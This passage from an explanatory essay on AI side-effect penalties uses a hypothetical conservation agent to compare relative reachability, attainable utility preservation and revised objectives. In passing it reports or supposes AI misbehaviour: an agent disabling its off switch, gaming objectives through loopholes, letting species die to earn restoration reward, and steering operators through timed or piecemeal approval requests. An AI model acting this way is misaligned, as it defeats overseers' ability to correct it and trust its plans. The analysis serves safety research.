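The number β sets the strength of the penalty. It should be high enough to make the agent walk around the vase, but low enough to let another agent break eggs for an omelette.

They propose measuring the difference by relative reachability. A state is reachable if the agent could still bring it about. Its reachability is 1 if the agent is already there and γ to the power of N if getting there takes N steps, where γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all possible states compared with the baseline, counting any gain as zero. When γ is 1, delays do not matter, so the penalty covers only irreversible changes.

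*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a related penalty called attainable utility preservation. (Alexander Turner, a computer scientist, is not the Turner who works with Colossal.) The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals, which the agent does not pursue. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each of these goals if it acted and if it did nothing. It loses reward in proportion to the sum of the differences.

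The extra goals can be random. In simple simulated rooms, an agent given as few as five random goals learned not to push a crate into a corner where it would be stuck. This works because an agent's abilities to reach different goals tend to rise and fall together, so preserving some of these abilities helps preserve its ability to reach the goal the designer should have specified.

To see how these penalties would apply to a frozen species, suppose the marsh voles are thriving on their island. The agent freezes cells from two hundred of them, then clears the island to save money. If it is certain to be able to restore the voles after N years, the state with voles on the island has a reachability of γ^N. An extra goal that earns one point for each year voles are alive keeps the same fraction of its attainable value. The table uses discount factors from the two groups' experiments and counts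 one step as one year.

| Time needed to restore the voles | Loss of reachability, γ = 1 | Loss of reachability, γ = 0.99 | Loss on the extra goal, γ = 0.996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | none | 5% | 2% |
| 20 years | none | 18% | 8% |
| 100 years | none | 63% | 33% |
| Restoration is impossible | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With γ = 1, freezing the voles therefore counts as no loss, provided restoration works. The other versions count it as a partial loss, which shrinks as the technology gets faster. The percentages also depend on an arbitrary choice of time step. If the same discounts applied to each day instead of each year, even a five-year delay would count as an almost total loss.

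None of the figures depends on whether the agent ever restores the voles. Both penalties measure what the agent could still do, so at the moment it clears the island, an agent that will reopen the store in 20 years gets the same penalty as one that never will.

This fits the purpose of the penalties. Turner and colleagues want designers to be able to correct a mistaken objective before the agent does permanent damage. If the designers see the empty island and object, they can tell the agent to bring back the voles. But this works only if restoration is as reliable as the agent believes and somebody is left to object, which would not be the case if the agent had also put all the humans in the vault.

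### Choosing the baseline and deciding what counts

In the invented world of 100 species, every species dies out if the agent does nothing. A penalty that compares the world with what would have happened without the agent therefore doesn't count those extinctions against it. The agent can buy ten vaults and let every living population disappear, and the loss measured by relative reachability is still zero.

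Attainable utility preservation has a different problem, because it penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues had good reason to penalise gains. When they penalised only losses, the agent disabled its off switch, because staying on increased what it could achieve. But saving a dying species, in a habitat or in a vault, also makes new things achievable, so the penalty would discourage the agent from doing either.

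A penalty based on comparing the world with its starting state would count the losses, but also changes the agent did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carried a dish towards a hungry customer. With relative reachability and this baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it. A conservation agent with the same penalty might try to stop the field mustard from evolving, and freezing it would be an effective way to do that.

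The agent might also undo its own good work. In another test, it earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, the intact vase counted as a continuing side effect, so some versions of the agent collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. An agent rewarded for each species it restored might likewise let the species die out again. Both groups prefer to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, which removes this incentive.

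Even with a good baseline, somebody has to specify which differences between states matter. *Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) illustrates the problem with a bucket of water. If an agent empties the bucket and refills it, most people would say it has undone the change, unless they cared about that particular water. The same question arises when an agent restores regent honeyeaters that sing the wrong song, or condors without their louse. Both restorations count as complete if the description of the world includes only species names, but nothing can ever be restored if the description includes every detail.

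Victoria Krakovna told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, that an impact measure probably cannot be useful if it is neutral about what people value. Her 2018 paper suggests giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from human feedback. The penalty could then protect the song, if the people giving feedback thought to mention it.

More recent work has made the strength of the penalty easier to set. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation and adjusts the strength while the agent is running, with a statistical guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. But the designer still has to decide which outcomes count as undesirable, including whether a species surviving only in a freezer is one.

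### Changing the objective

A designer could instead change the objective so that storage no longer scores so well. *Low impact*, an article from the AI safety reference site Arbital, describes a general difficulty called the "nearest unblocked neighbor". When a designer blocks an agent's best plan, the agent may choose a similar plan that the new rule doesn't quite cover.

We can test some possible corrections by adding another option to the invented example. The agent can keep an indoor colony of a species for 1, with a 90% chance that the colony survives.

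| Objective | Best plan | Expected wild populations | Expected living populations | Expected restorable species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restorable species | 10 vaults | 0 | 0 | almost 100 |
| Living populations anywhere | 100 colonies | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Unbroken lineages | 100 colonies | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Wild populations | 20 habitats | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Wild populations, with storage only as a backup | 20 habitats | 18 | 18 | 18 |
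| Wild populations (weight 0.2) and restorable species (weight 0.8) | 2 vaults and 16 habitats | 14.4 | 14.4 | 99.8 |

**Counting living populations** stops the agent from relying on vaults, but the agent then moves all the species indoors. The designer could require a minimum population size to limit inbreeding, and the agent would probably keep each colony at exactly that size, because larger colonies would leave fewer resources for saving other species. It would also have no reason to keep samples unless they made the living populations safer.

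**Requiring wild habitat** excludes the colonies. The designer would need to define "wild", perhaps by adapting the Red List's test of whether a population could last ten years without intensive help. An agent could still meet that test with few resources by choosing small reserves and species that need little space, or by removing predators from the reserves. It might also drive people off the land, since the objective does not count them. This correction also harms species that have lost their habitat. A captive colony would score nothing unless the agent could eventually release some of its animals, so the agent might close a colony before it found a suitable place to release them.

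**Valuing unbroken lineages** gives the agent a reason to avoid gaps, but a very small colony can keep a lineage going, and so might a tank of frozen embryos if dormant embryos count as organisms. The designer could require each population to keep evolving in response to other species, which would rule out the tank and many of the colonies. However, a strict rule against gaps would give the agent no reason to restore a species once its lineage had broken. If the last marsh vole died, the agent would save money by switching off the freezer that held the species' cells, even if they were still good. The agent would also have to decide what to do about lineages that were ending naturally.

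**Treating storage as backup only** is closer to how conservationists already use archives. A sample is valued only for restocking a population that is living in the wild or has recently been lost from a habitat that is still protected. In the example, buying one vault and 18 habitats would leave 17.9 wild populations after restocking, while buying 20 habitats and no vault would leave 18. The agent would therefore narrowly decide against the vault, and 82 species would die out without leaving a sample. With a budget of 110, it would buy the vault, because doing so would protect more populations.

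The main loophole is the word "backup", because an agent could call a species temporarily stored and never set a date for its return. The designer could prevent this by penalizing the agent for every year in which a species has no wild population. Restoring a species should earn no reward beyond ending that penalty, since the agent might otherwise let species die out so that it could be rewarded for restoring them.

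In this example, the mixed objective in the last row gives the best result for someone who wants both living nature and a good chance of recovering what has been lost. It protects slightly fewer habitats than an objective based only on wild populations, but keeps samples of nearly everything. The weights do not need to be exact, because each extra vault adds so little. They would need to be more exact in real choices, where the agent might find other ways to improve restorability, such as the research programme that was worth more than 16 habitats. Somebody also has to define a wild population well enough that the agent cannot satisfy the definition with something much poorer.

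### Asking people first

An agent could leave some of these decisions to people. *Low impact* suggests using an impact measure to find a plan's largest effects and asking the operators about them. The end of a hundred living populations should rank high among these effects, even if the agent's own objective gives it no weight. The operators could then reject a plan to move every species into storage without having to define "wild" or "restorable" in advance.

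Human oversight takes time and attention. Operators can examine one plan for a hundred species, but they cannot check every purchase by an agent managing reserves around the world, so the agent would have to learn from a limited number of answers. Krakovna and colleagues think it is unclear how well an agent could learn a general rule for avoiding side effects this way, because that depends on how varied the examples are and how well the agent generalises from them. They suggest combining human oversight with a penalty, so that people do not have to supply all the information.

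The operators can also make mistakes, such as overestimating what a laboratory can restore. *Low impact* warns that an agent may have an incentive to influence the people who approve its plans. The agent could do this without lying, for example by waiting until a habitat was badly damaged and then asking them to choose between an expensive rescue and a cheap vault.

An agent could also ask for approval one species at a time. Each request might seem reasonable, because the samples would be safe in two vaults and keeping the habitat would be expensive. After a hundred approvals, no living populations would be left, although the operators had never agreed to that outcome. To prevent this, the operators would need to see the combined effect of their past approvals each time they reviewed a new request, and to limit how many species could lack a living population at once.
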